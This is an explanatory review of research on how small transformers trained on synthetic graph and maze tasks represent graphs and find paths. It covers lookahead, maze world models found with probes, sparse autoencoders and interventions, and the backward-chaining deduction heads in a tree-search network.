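# How transformers learn to find paths and search graphs in synthetic tasks

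## Graphs, paths and one pass through a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. The large language models behind today's chatbots are transformers with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Researchers also train far smaller transformers on route puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze, choosing which of two turnings leads to a given place, or deciding whether any route joins two points. Ordinary programs solved such puzzles long ago, but the puzzles are useful for studying transformers because researchers know every right answer, can generate as many puzzles as training requires, and can examine in detail how a network of only a few layers works.

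### Graphs and mazes

All of these puzzles are questions about graphs. *Basic Graph Algorithms* (Erickson, 2017) defines a graph as a finite, non-empty set of vertices together with a set of edges, each of which is a pair of vertices. In an undirected graph the pairs have no order, so one can follow an edge either way, while in a directed graph the edge u→v leads only from u to v. A path is a chain of edges, each beginning where the last one ended, that passes through no vertex twice. If some path leads from u to v, then v is reachable from u. The length of a path is its number of edges, and the distance from u to v is the length of a shortest path from u to v. The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two vertices that a path connects.

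A maze fits this definition directly. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats each cell as a vertex and each opening between neighbouring cells as an undirected edge, so a maze is a square grid with some edges missing. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) starts from a full grid, keeps a random subset of edges that forms a spanning tree (all cells joined, no loops), picks two vertices as the ends, and then draws the image. Its 5×5 mazes have only a 3×3 grid of vertices, joined by 8 edges, because the squares between neighbouring vertices, open or walled, count towards the size. Exactly one path joins any two vertices in a tree, so that path is also the shortest. The library from Ivanitskiy and colleagues can also open extra walls at random, which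 creates loops, so a maze may have several equally short solutions.

One small directed graph is enough to illustrate most of the questions in this field. Call it the two-branch graph. It has 17 vertices and 16 edges:

```
      → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8 → 9   (goal)
    1
      → 10 → 11 → 12 → 13 → 14 → 15 → 16 → 17
```

The start is vertex 1, the goal is vertex 9, and the task is to name the vertex that comes after 1 on the way to the goal. The answer is 2. The rest of the path is easy to find because each later vertex has only one outgoing edge. The vertices are numbered in order here only to make the example easier to read. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) train networks on this kind of task and shuffle the vertex numbers in every example, so that a vertex's number gives no hint of its place in the graph.

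How hard is the choice at vertex 1? Saparov and colleagues measure it by the lookahead, the number of steps that a search must go from the start before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones:

L = min { |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| }

Here P is the path from start to goal, the Sᵢ are the other paths that leave the start and share nothing else with P, and |·| is the number of edges. The formula has two terms because there are two ways to find the right branch. One can follow it to the goal, which takes |P| steps, or follow every wrong branch to its end and choose by elimination, which works because the task guarantees that the goal is reachable. Whichever takes fewer steps sets the difficulty. In the two-branch graph both branches have eight edges, so the lookahead is 8. If the lower branch stopped at vertex 12, the lookahead would drop to 3, although the distance to the goal and the diameter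 would both still be 8.

### Three ways to search

Breadth-first search explores a graph in rings. It marks the start with distance 0, then every vertex one edge away with distance 1, then every unmarked vertex one edge beyond those with distance 2, and so on. In the two-branch graph, the rings are {2, 10}, {3, 11}, and so on up to {9, 17} in the eighth round. Because it visits the rings in order of distance, the search reaches the goal by a shortest path. To find the first step of that path, it records the previous vertex for each vertex it reaches, then follows these records back from 9 to 2.

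Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes. In the rule that Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, the search moves from the current vertex to an unvisited child (a vertex that an edge from the current one leads to) and marks it as visited. If no such child remains, it goes back to the vertex from which it first reached the current one. It stops at the goal, or at the start once it has exhausted every branch. If it turns from 1 towards 2 first, it reaches the goal, 9, in eight moves. If it turns towards 10 first, it takes 24 moves: eight down to 17, eight back to 1 and eight more to 9. Depth-first search needs little memory, but when a graph has several paths to the goal, the one it finds may not be the shortest.

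Both methods advance one edge at a time. Repeated doubling does not. *All-Pairs Shortest Paths*, another chapter of Erickson's textbook, credits the idea to Michael Fischer and Albert Meyer: cut a path at its middle vertex and treat it as two shorter paths. Write dist(u, v, ℓ) for the length of the shortest path from u to v that uses at most ℓ edges. Then

dist(u, v, ℓ) = minₓ [ dist(u, x, ℓ/2) + dist(x, v, ℓ/2) ]

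where x runs over all vertices that could serve as the midpoint. At the outset one has only the edges themselves, the paths of length 1. One round of joining gives every path of up to two edges, the next every path of up to four. For vertex 1 in the two-branch graph the known region grows like this:

| Round of joining | Longest path covered | Vertices found reachable from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 edge | 2, 10 |
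| 1 | 2 edges | 2–3, 10–11 |
| 2 | 4 edges | 2–5, 10–13 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 2–9, 10–17 |

In the third round, the procedure joins the path from 1 to 5 with the path from 5 to 9, so it reaches the goal after three rounds instead of eight. However, it must do the same for every pair of vertices, not only the pair in the question. Round 3 can use the path from 5 to 9 only because round 2 built it. With 17 vertices, there are 17³ = 4,913 combinations of u, x and v to check in each round, while breadth-first search passes over 16 edges once. Doubling is a wasteful way to answer a single question on a machine that does one operation at a time, but it works very well on a machine that does thousands at once and can run only a few rounds. A transformer is closer to the second kind of machine.

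### What happens to the graph inside a transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, symbols from a fixed vocabulary. For graph tasks, each vertex usually has its own token. Ma and Sojoudi write each edge as three tokens (the vertex it leaves, the vertex it enters and a separator), list all the edges, and then add the goal, a marker that starts the answer, and the start vertex. Including an opening token, the two-branch graph takes 52 tokens. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) encode mazes similarly in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They give each grid cell a token, list the openings between cells in random order with a semicolon after each, and then add the two ends of the route.

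The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the maze models of Spies and colleagues). This vector, kept at each position from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. A layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Ma and Sojoudi write the update as

X⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = X⁽ˡ⁾ + σ( Atten⁽ˡ⁾( X⁽ˡ⁾ ) )

where X⁽ˡ⁾ holds the vectors of all positions on entry to layer l, Atten stands for the attention heads of that layer and σ replaces negative numbers by zero. Most transformers follow attention with a further block that processes each position by itself and also adds its result to the stream.

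Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It takes the dot product of the query at the receiving position with the key at every other position, turns these products into weights, and adds the weighted values to the receiving position. This lets the head look up information by content. For example, a query for "edges that leave vertex 1" has high products with the keys at positions that hold such edges, so the head retrieves the vertices those edges enter.

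In the two-branch graph, a first-layer head at the token 2 in the edge 1→2 can copy the token before it, so that this one position holds the whole edge. Ma and Sojoudi build their first layer to do this. In the second layer, the last position, which holds the start vertex 1, can fetch the ends of all edges that leave 1. Its vector then contains 2 and 10, with nothing yet to distinguish them. A head there can look up the edges that leave 2 and 10 only in the third layer, because it needs 2 and 10 as search terms and the last position doesn't have them until the second layer has finished. All the heads in a layer work in parallel from the same incoming vectors, so none can use what another head in that layer writes. More heads or longer vectors therefore allow more lookups at once, but a longer sequence of lookups requires more layers.

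This is how depth limits a forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the layers. If the last position moved one edge per layer in this way, it would first hold vertex 9 after the ninth layer. The maze models of Spies and colleagues have six layers. The main model of Saparov and colleagues also has six, yet it handles lookaheads well beyond that. However, the walk just described uses only one of the 52 positions. If the edge positions extend their own stretches of path at the same time, the network has what it needs for doubling, and the number of layers required grows far more slowly than the length of the path (theorems on depth make this exact).

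After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To produce a whole path, the network runs repeatedly, each time with the last predicted vertex added to its input. Each new token therefore gets another forward pass through all the layers. This is why a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer, can spread a computation that would not fit into a single pass over several passes.

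Language models add one restriction, causal masking, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a shuffled edge list, the edge 2→3 may come after 3→4. The position holding 3→4 then cannot receive information about 2→3, so the two edges must be joined at the later position or at the end of the input. When the goal comes after the edges, as in Ma and Sojoudi's format, the edge positions cannot use it and can only compute facts that would be useful for any goal. Saparov and colleagues removed the mask from their main model for this reason, and Ma and Sojoudi also do without it in their constructions for deeper networks. Both papers' results on the use of layers therefore apply to a somewhat less restricted model than a GPT-style language model.

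### Where the graph comes from

Papers in this area most often present the graph as an edge list in the input. Each example can contain a new graph, which the network has to assemble from scattered tokens. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this part of their prompt an "adjacency list", but in Erickson's textbook that term means a separate list of neighbours for each vertex. Edges can also be written as sentences. Saparov and colleagues also trained networks on conditionals such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", each of which represents one edge.

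An adjacency matrix is a square table with a row and a column for every vertex, and a 1 wherever an edge leads from the row's vertex to the column's. For the two-branch graph it has 289 entries, of which 16 are ones. A transformer can take one row per position, so each vertex's vector starts with all its neighbours and the model doesn't have to collect them from an edge list. This alone can shift results on depth by a layer or two. The table grows with the square of the number of vertices, however few edges there are.

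The third possibility is to leave the graph out of the input. All training examples come from one fixed graph, the prompt gives only a start and a goal, and the network has to store the edges in its weights during training. When each prompt contains a new graph, success on unseen graphs is evidence of a general procedure. A network that has memorised one graph can only be tested on pairs of vertices that did not occur together in training, and a good score may reflect either a procedure or just a convenient arrangement of the stored vertices. Findings from one setting therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other without further evidence.

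### Reading a network and testing it

Researchers often use three tools to find out what a trained network does. The first, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the maze has an opening between two particular cells. Researchers must decide beforehand which property to look for. The second, a sparse autoencoder, doesn't require that decision. It is another network that rewrites an internal vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then has to rebuild the original from that list. Researchers hope that each non-zero entry, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing. Spies and colleagues argue for sparse autoencoders because a network may not encode a maze in the form that a probe assumes. The third tool is the causal intervention, in which researchers change an internal value,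 let the rest of the network run, and see what happens to the output.

Only the last of these shows that the network uses the information. A probe may read the openings of a maze off a vector with high accuracy even though no later layer uses them, and an autoencoder's features have the same weakness. Suppose we run the network on the two-branch graph twice, first with goal 9, where the right answer is 2, and then with goal 17, where it is 10. Activation patching copies one internal vector from the second run into the same place in the first. If the answer changes from 2 to 10, that vector carries information about the goal that the choice depends on. If the answer stays the same, we can conclude less, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere or the patch may have missed part of the code. Spies and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for representations that preserve the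 structure of the environment and also affect what the network does.

### Why the two-branch question is worth asking

Finding a path has the same form as finding a proof. Saparov and colleagues give the example of proving, from the fact that Alice is a mammal, that she can shiver. One rule leads from "mammal" to "has fur" and another to "warm-blooded", but only "warm-blooded" leads to shivering. Someone writing the proof one line at a time faces the same choice as at vertex 1 of the two-branch graph, and has to know which rule to use before writing the first step. Language models of the time made mistakes at such forks. Saparov and colleagues could not tell from the large models whether the cause was a lack of suitable training data, too few weights or a limit of the architecture. In a small network, researchers can vary each of these separately.

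The same experiments can also answer more detailed questions. They can show what the network stores about the graph and in which layer, and whether it searches forwards from the start, backwards from the goal or from every node at once. They can also show how many layers it needs for a given distance, whether ordinary training finds a procedure that the architecture is known to permit, and whether it still does so on larger graphs. Whether large pretrained models do anything similar with a graph described in words is a separate and harder question, because researchers don't control their training data.

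We cannot answer these questions from a high score alone. On the two-branch graph, a random guess is right half the time. A network that only checks whether some neighbour of the start has an edge to the goal will solve every puzzle whose path has two edges, so it will appear to search well if most of the test puzzles are that short. A rule like this, which gives right answers on typical graphs without searching, is called a shortcut. On the two-branch graph, where the goal is eight edges away, a network using this shortcut can only guess.

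## How a transformer trained on mazes stores the maze

The transformer receives a maze as a shuffled list of openings between cells. To find a route, it has to combine entries that are far apart in the list. It might do this by first building a map, a record in its vectors of which neighbouring cells are joined. Two teams with some members in common looked for such a map. In 2023 they could read one from a single vector, but had no proof that the network used it. In 2024 they changed the map inside a network, and the route changed too.

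### Reading walls off a single vector

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues analysed two GPT-style models in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023). The larger one, jirpy, has 12 layers and 9.6 million weights and learned from mazes with forks. The smaller one, hallway, has 6 layers and 1.2 million weights and learned only from mazes without forks, where no cell has more than two openings. A workshop version of the paper appeared as *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*.

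Each prompt ends with a marker that opens the path. Attention can by then have carried information from the whole prompt to this position, so the team trained linear probes on its vector alone. For every cell (x, y), direction d and layer l they fitted a vector p such that

Rₗ · pₗ(x, y, d) > 0.5 when a wall stands on side d of the cell

where Rₗ is the residual stream at the marker. A 6×6 maze needs 144 such probes per layer. At layer 2 of jirpy the probes reconstructed whole mazes, with an occasional missing or invented wall, and their accuracy fell in later layers. In the team's wider set of models, those with probe accuracy above 90% mostly gave their best readings at layer 2 as well, while the probes on poor maze solvers never got beyond 80%. For comparison, take a 6×6 maze that joins all its cells without loops. Someone who puts walls around the outside and none inside gets 65% of the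 144 answers right without looking at the maze.

The evidence that the map mattered was circumstantial. The probes found no clear map in hallway, which never had to choose between paths. In jirpy, the map became clearer during the stretches of training when maze solving improved most. Some models in the wider set did well even though the probes found no map in them, but the best had one. A readable map also did not guarantee a legal route. On unseen 6×6 mazes with forks, jirpy reached the goal 99.2% of the time but produced exactly the right path only 82.4% of the time. Its wrong paths often went through a wall.

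In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda (2023) warns that a probe can compute a property from simpler information instead of reading it off the network, and that a powerful enough probe could do the network's whole job. Linear probes are too simple to do much of that, but their results don't show whether later layers use the property. For Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, researchers showed that later layers do use the internal board by editing it, after which the predicted moves changed to match.

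To make the same edit on a maze model, researchers would push the vector along a probe's direction to add or remove a wall, then check whether the path changes. The 2023 paper reports no such test and calls its own evidence "suggestive but incomplete". The poster *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* lists the map's causal role among the open questions. Spies and colleagues later reported that attempts to intervene with linear probes had failed, and that the earlier work had not isolated any feature that affected the output. A failed intervention doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, and the 2024 study largely tried to find a better way to edit the map.

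### The prompt and the two models

The mazes in both studies come from the maze-dataset library. *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example of the input for a 5×5 maze. The maze has 24 openings between neighbouring cells, each written as four tokens. For example, the opening between (1,3) and (0,3) is written as the first cell, a double arrow, the second cell and a semicolon. Markers open and close the list of openings. The start cell (1,3) and the goal cell (2,3) follow, each between its own pair of markers, and then a marker that opens the path. The model has to write the route after these 105 tokens.

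The start and the goal in this example are neighbours on the grid, but a wall stands between them, so the correct route loops through most of the maze and takes 15 steps. A network that only moved towards the goal would go straight through the wall.

Spies and colleagues trained on two kinds of maze, 5×5 grids with every cell joined and 6×6 grids with only some of the cells joined, none of them with loops. They placed both inside a 7×7 lattice, so that the tokens for all 49 cells occurred in training. Full 7×7 mazes, which have 48 openings, never did, and could therefore serve as a test on larger mazes. After a broad search over model settings the team picked the best model for each of two ways of encoding position:

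| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Length of each vector | 512 | 512 |
| Weights | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

Attention alone ignores token order, so a transformer needs a signal of each token's position. Stan learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. These 512 vectors of 512 entries each account for the whole difference in size between the two models. Terry instead uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that their match depends on how far apart the two tokens are. On sequences longer than any in training, Stan uses position vectors that training never adjusted, while Terry still works with distances like those in training.

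### How the first layer collects each opening

A semicolon has the same token vector wherever it occurs, so at the input it holds no information about the maze. But it comes after both cells of its entry, so it is a convenient place to combine them. In both models, first-layer heads attend from each semicolon to the token one or three places back, and these are the two cells that the entry joins. All four of Terry's first-layer heads do this, as do three of Stan's eight.

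The three heads in Stan divide the work by whether a cell is even or odd. A cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. Two neighbouring cells always differ in this way, like adjacent squares on a chessboard. Head 3 attends mostly to the even cell in each entry and head 7 mostly to the odd one, while head 5 often splits its attention between the two and sometimes stands in for head 7. Head 3 therefore handles one cell of each entry and heads 5 and 7 handle the other, whichever cell comes first. This is useful because the library writes the two cells of an opening in either order.

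An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from but not what it writes. In the first layer, researchers can calculate what a head writes directly from the weights, because no earlier layer has changed the token vectors. Spies and colleagues multiplied each cell's token vector by the matrix that turns attended tokens into output. The results for head 3 were large for even cells and small for odd ones, and those for heads 5 and 7 were mostly the reverse. The pattern in Terry was much less tidy, with heads that seem to specialise in even or odd cells within particular parts of the grid.

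Up to about position 100 in the sequence, Stan's heads attend one and three places back, as described. After that, they attend five and seven places back, to the cells of the previous entry. The list for a 5×5 maze ends at position 96, so the change begins just past the length of those training examples. It may be an early sign of Stan's trouble with long inputs, which later complicates the interventions.

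### Finding the features that stand for openings

Attention patterns suggest a map but don't show which direction in the vector represents a given opening. To find these directions, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream just after the first layer. It has 2,048 features, of which on average about 21 are active for Terry and 28 for Stan. When the researchers fed the autoencoder's reconstructed vectors back into the models, the average error on the output tokens stayed the same (8.18 for Terry, 6.35 for Stan). When they used zeros instead, it rose to 8.52 and 8.61. Because the rise for Terry was small, this check could not have shown much damage in that model even if the autoencoder had lost something important.

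Next they had to find which of the 2,048 features corresponded to each opening. Comparing mazes with and without a given opening worked only in some cases, because features differ in how strongly they respond and an extra opening can also change the solution, which alters features connected with the path. So the team used decision trees, which classify an input through a short series of tests, such as whether feature 250 is above a certain value. For each possible opening, they trained a tree on 10,000 feature vectors taken at the semicolon right after an entry. Half came from entries for that opening, and the tree learned to tell them from the rest. The features that a tree tests are the ones that carry information about its opening.

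In Terry, a single feature was nearly always enough to identify an opening. Feature 250, for example, marks the opening between (1,2) and (1,3). Stan's trees needed two features for each opening. Feature 1422 appeared every time, and the other was specific to that opening.

The team had now found the map in two independent ways, once from the heads' weights and once from the autoencoder, and it compared the results. From the heads one can predict the vector that an opening e should leave at its semicolon:

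v(e) = Σₕ Σ꜀ aₕ꜀ Wₕ t꜀

where h runs over the three heads, c over the two cells of the opening, t꜀ is the cell's token vector, Wₕ is the matrix that determines what head h writes, and aₕ꜀ is the attention that head h pays to cell c. For Stan these predictions pointed in almost the same direction as the autoencoder's features, but only after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the generic feature from the specific one. They chose 0.6 because it gave the closest match, so the agreement is a little less independent than it looks, although one number can't account for a match across dozens of openings.

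A more direct check does not need that correction. In a maze with a given opening, the researchers patched one head, replacing its output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without that opening, and measured the change in the opening's feature. Patching the heads expected to produce a feature reduced it, and the division of the grid between Stan's heads matched the earlier analysis. Patching also changed the features in Terry, but the researchers could not tell which head was responsible for which part of the maze.

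### Why Stan uses two features for one opening

Spies and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the position encoding. Stan adds position vectors to the same stream that holds the cells. If its heads separate the two imperfectly, some of what they write at a semicolon will be a general signal that isn't tied to any particular opening. Terry has no position vectors in its stream to separate out. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same pair of features, so the split is a property of Stan and not an accident of one autoencoder. It is much less certain that the position encoding causes the split, because the comparison uses only one model of each kind and the two also differ in their number of heads.

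The two-part code could explain why the interventions failed. In a model like Stan, the single direction that a probe finds for an opening mixes the specific feature with the generic one. Moving the vector along that direction also changes the generic semicolon signal, so later layers may receive input unlike anything in training. Spies and colleagues conclude from this that autoencoders are generally better suited than probes to isolating a network's map, but two maze models are too little evidence for such a general claim.

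Another possible explanation is that later layers could still read the original openings at the semicolons, where the map is stored. The 2023 probes read the vector at the marker that opens the path, and if the researchers edited only that marker, the openings stored at the semicolons were unchanged. Both explanations could be true.

### Switching openings on and off

The team tested the features by replacing the stream after the first layer with the autoencoder's version, changing one feature, and letting the remaining five layers run. To add an opening, they raised its feature to the highest value observed in a small sample of mazes. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each opening and counted a success when the model solved the original maze correctly and, after the change, behaved as if the opening had appeared or disappeared.

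In the 5×5 example above, switching on the feature for an opening between (1,3) and (2,3) should shorten the route from 15 steps to one. Spies and colleagues did something similar with Terry. When they raised feature 250, the model's path went through the wall between (1,2) and (1,3). The prompt still described the old maze, so the later layers must have taken the opening from the edited map. This use of the edited map distinguishes the result from the one in 2023 and is why the team calls the representation a world model.

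Most interventions worked less well when the researchers set every added feature to 10 instead of its own observed maximum.

Stan gave the more surprising result. The researchers raised only the specific feature for an opening, at semicolons that belonged to other openings, and Stan took the new opening into account in 35% of cases. Yet Stan cannot handle a prompt that lists so many openings. In the team's test on longer mazes, only models with rotary encoding, which Stan lacks, solved any. Stan's weakness with long inputs therefore seems to lie largely in how it reads the list, since its later layers can sometimes use a map with more openings than it saw in training.

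### Is adding an opening easier than removing one?

Spies and colleagues report that adding openings works better than removing them, and suggest that a transformer relies more on the presence of openings than on their absence. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary implies.

Every removal failed in Stan because the test prompts were longer than those it was trained on, not because of how the model uses its map. The training mazes have no loops, so removing an opening cuts the maze in two and leaves no alternative to a path that crossed it. A sensible removal test therefore has to start with a maze that has an extra opening, which makes the prompt longer. These prompts had more openings than Stan had seen in training, and it failed on them even before an opening was removed.

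This leaves Terry, which can handle longer prompts. The researchers plotted its success rate for each opening, and adding openings worked better than removing them. But the additions also changed the stream in more places. An opening that the prompt doesn't list has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers had to raise its feature at every semicolon. In a 5×5 maze, this writes the new opening into the stream 24 times at full strength. A removal only has to delete the feature at the one semicolon where it was active, because it is almost always exactly zero at the others. The researchers found little difference between switching it off at one semicolon and at all of them. After a removal, the opening's cells also remain in the prompt, so a later layer could in principle read the opening again.

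The asymmetry may come from the network, as the paper proposes, or from comparing the effect of adding two dozen copies of a signal with the effect of removing one. Adding the feature at a single semicolon, or blocking attention to the two cells while removing the feature, would help to decide between these explanations. The finding comes from one model and one procedure.

### Later work on maps in transformers

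Spies and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, and follow-up work has turned to other tasks without repeating the maze experiments. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues listed the outside groups that had used their maze library by October 2025. Those groups used it for new training methods, diffusion models and benchmarks for large models, and none studied the map inside a maze transformer. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites the maze findings as background, but it tests pretrained language models on mazes without examining their internals.

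The closest parallel comes from Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions and found that its vectors represent the board by rows, columns and boxes, the units to which the rules apply, rather than cell by cell. This supports one part of the argument that Spies and colleagues make for autoencoders, because a researcher who probed only for the content of each cell would have looked for the board in the wrong form. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a different case, a map held in a network's weights. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they showed by intervention that a model trained on taxi routes uses an accurate internal map of Manhattan, even though it sometimes loses track of its position and outputs moves where there is no street.

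### From the map to the path

To find a route, the later layers have to combine several openings with the goal. In the 5×5 example, the start cell opens to both (0,3) and (1,4), and the features for these two openings don't indicate which one leads to the goal. The interventions show that the later layers use the map, but not which layer does what, whether the search begins at the start or at the goal, or whether the network searches at all.

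A high score on mazes doesn't settle this either, because a maze with a long solution can require little lookahead. This maze's solution is 15 steps long, but its lookahead is only 2 because the branch through (1,4) ends after two steps, at (0,4). How often such mazes occur depends on how the library generates them.

The 2023 study offers one clue about the later stages. In the last layer of hallway, the team found what it called an adjacency head. As the model writes the path, this head attends mostly to cells one step from the current cell along open passages, and mostly ignores neighbours behind a wall. It could help supply the legal next moves, but the team identified it by correlation and did not test whether removing it made the paths worse. The probes also found no clear map in hallway, so the head and the map come from two different networks. Nobody has shown the two working together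 in one maze model, though researchers have since traced how networks trained on trees and on reachability compute a path from layer to layer.

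## Tracing a path back from the goal, one edge per layer

The mazes of the last section are trees whose edges can be crossed in either direction. If every edge instead points away from the start, each vertex except the start has exactly one edge leading into it, and a path is much easier to find. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer on trees of this kind and worked out most of how it finds paths.

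### The task and the network

Each example is a binary tree with 16 vertices, whose edges lead from the root towards the leaves. The researchers pick a leaf at random as the goal, and the network has to write out the path from the root to that leaf. Removing vertex 17 from the two-branch graph gives a valid example, with root 1 and leaves 9 and 16. One of the trees illustrated in the paper has almost the same shape, with a branch of nine edges that leads to the goal and another of six.

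The prompt lists the 15 edges in random order, each as a source vertex, a target vertex and a separator. The goal, a colon and the root follow, for a total of 48 tokens. Each vertex has two tokens, one for edges that leave it and one for edges that enter it. The network uses causal masking and has six layers, one attention head per layer, vectors of 128 numbers and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

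The extra forward passes for later vertices don't help with the first step. In the two-branch graph the network has to choose between 2 and 10 in a single pass.

### Why backwards is easier

A forward search from vertex 1 has to track both branches until one reaches 9, then determine which first step led there. A backward search from 9 finds only 8, then only 7, because each vertex has one parent. It needs only one lookup per step and can't follow a wrong branch.

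Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, measured the difference with a much weaker two-layer, attention-only network. It reached only 54% accuracy after 50 passes through the training data when it had to write the path from root to leaf, but 99.7% after two passes when it could write the same path from leaf to root. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that even one layer can learn the root-to-leaf task if it first writes out the backward path. The network of Brinkmann and colleagues is not allowed to write the path backwards, so it has to trace it inside its layers.

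### Climbing the tree

The first layer's head copies the source vertex of each edge into the position of the target vertex, as the first layer does in the construction by Ma and Sojoudi. It also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, where the network will predict the next vertex.

From the second layer on, attention heads at the last position trace the path backward, one edge per layer. Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads. A deduction head looks for the edge that enters the vertex the last position has just reached, and copies that edge's source back to the last position. This is the reverse of an induction head, a well-known type of head in language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it.

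In the two-branch graph, layer 1 puts 9 at the last position. Layer 2 finds the edge 8→9 and adds 8, and layers 3 to 6 add 7, 6, 5 and 4 in turn. The network has only six layers, so the search stops at 4, five edges above the goal and three short of the root. In general, a network with L layers can climb L−1 edges this way, because the first layer only prepares the search.

### Testing the climb

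Linear probes support the account of the first layer. The team scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a probe misses correct answers or gives wrong ones. A probe at the target token recovered the edge with a score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the source token the score reached only 0.19, as expected, because causal masking hides the target that comes next. The score for recovering the goal at the path positions rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

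To check that the network uses the chain, the team applied causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. The hypothesis is that the head in layer ℓ writes the vertex ℓ−1 edges above the goal and that nothing else about the tree affects what it writes. If so, one can replace the head's output with its output on any other tree that has the same vertex at that height. In the two-branch graph, the layer 3 head should write 7, so its output on a different tree with 7 two edges above the goal should do equally well. The score is

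(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where each L is a prediction loss: that of the network after the swap, of a model that gives every token equal probability, and of the intact network. A score of 1 means that the swap did no harm.

For paths of up to five edges, the score stayed close to 1 for every head. On longer paths, it stayed high for the heads in the first four layers, but swapping the heads of layers 5 and 6 made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those two heads must do something else on these paths.

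An earlier experiment by two members of the team supports the first step. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, a research hackathon report, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) ran a similar network on the same tree with two different goals. Swapping the vector at the goal's position before the first layer strongly affected the choice at the fork, but swapping it after that layer had little effect because the head had already copied the goal elsewhere.

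### Chains from other starting points

Five edges aren't enough for many of these trees, where a path can have up to 15, so the network climbs from several vertices at once. It does this at positions that hold nothing the task still needs, such as separators, or source tokens whose content the first layer has already copied to the target. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. In the first layer, each one receives some vertex of the tree, and the following layers climb from there just as they climb from the goal. The last two layers then combine the path segments at the last position.

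Suppose one register starts from 6 and another from 3. In the two-branch graph the search could go like this:

| After layer | Last position has reached | First register | Second register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3, by joining the first register's chain | | |
| 6 | 1, by joining the second register's chain | | |

In this idealised example, the last position holds all eight edges of the path after six layers and can predict 2. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the merging as a search for chains that overlap, as these do at 6 and 3, but they did not identify the computation that joins them.

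Because the registers come before the goal in the prompt, their starting vertices are set without information about it and depend mostly on each register's position. Across 1,000 trees, the register at position 36 usually started at vertex 6, or at another vertex when 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. Since the vertex numbers are random, 6 may be anywhere in the tree. The network therefore relies on several registers, some of which happen to start on the goal's path.

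Two tests support this account. In the first, a probe on the register positions after layer 4 recovered the chains with an F1 score of 0.93. The team derived the correct answers for this probe from the network's attention patterns, so the score shows only that the vectors contain what the attention suggests. In the second, a causal test, the team replaced the register vectors after layer 4 with vectors from another tree and measured how far the score of the right vertex fell relative to that of the wrong one. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a large effect beyond five, where the single chain runs out. However, the predictions did not depend on the registers alone, and part of the remainder comes from a cruder rule.

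### A rule for guessing at a fork

The heads in layers 5 and 6 also favour children of the current vertex that have children of their own. They attend to every edge except those that leave the current vertex, and each one raises the score of its source and lowers the score of its target. Vertices already on the path lower their own scores.

At vertex 1 of the two-branch graph, the heads skip 1→2 and 1→10. The edge 2→3 raises the score of vertex 2 and no edge lowers it, and 10→11 does the same for vertex 10. Vertices 3 to 8 each have one edge that raises their score and one that lowers it, so their scores barely change, while the scores of the leaves 9 and 16 only fall. The rule narrows the choice to 2 and 10 but doesn't distinguish between them. If the lower branch ended at 10, no edge would raise that vertex's score, and the rule would select 2.

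This rule helps in small trees. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 vertices, leaving three for all the side branches, so a wrong branch is often a single leaf. In effect, the network eliminates a wrong branch only if that branch ends after one step. Probes for the children of the current vertex scored 0.00 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6, so this information appears very late in the network.

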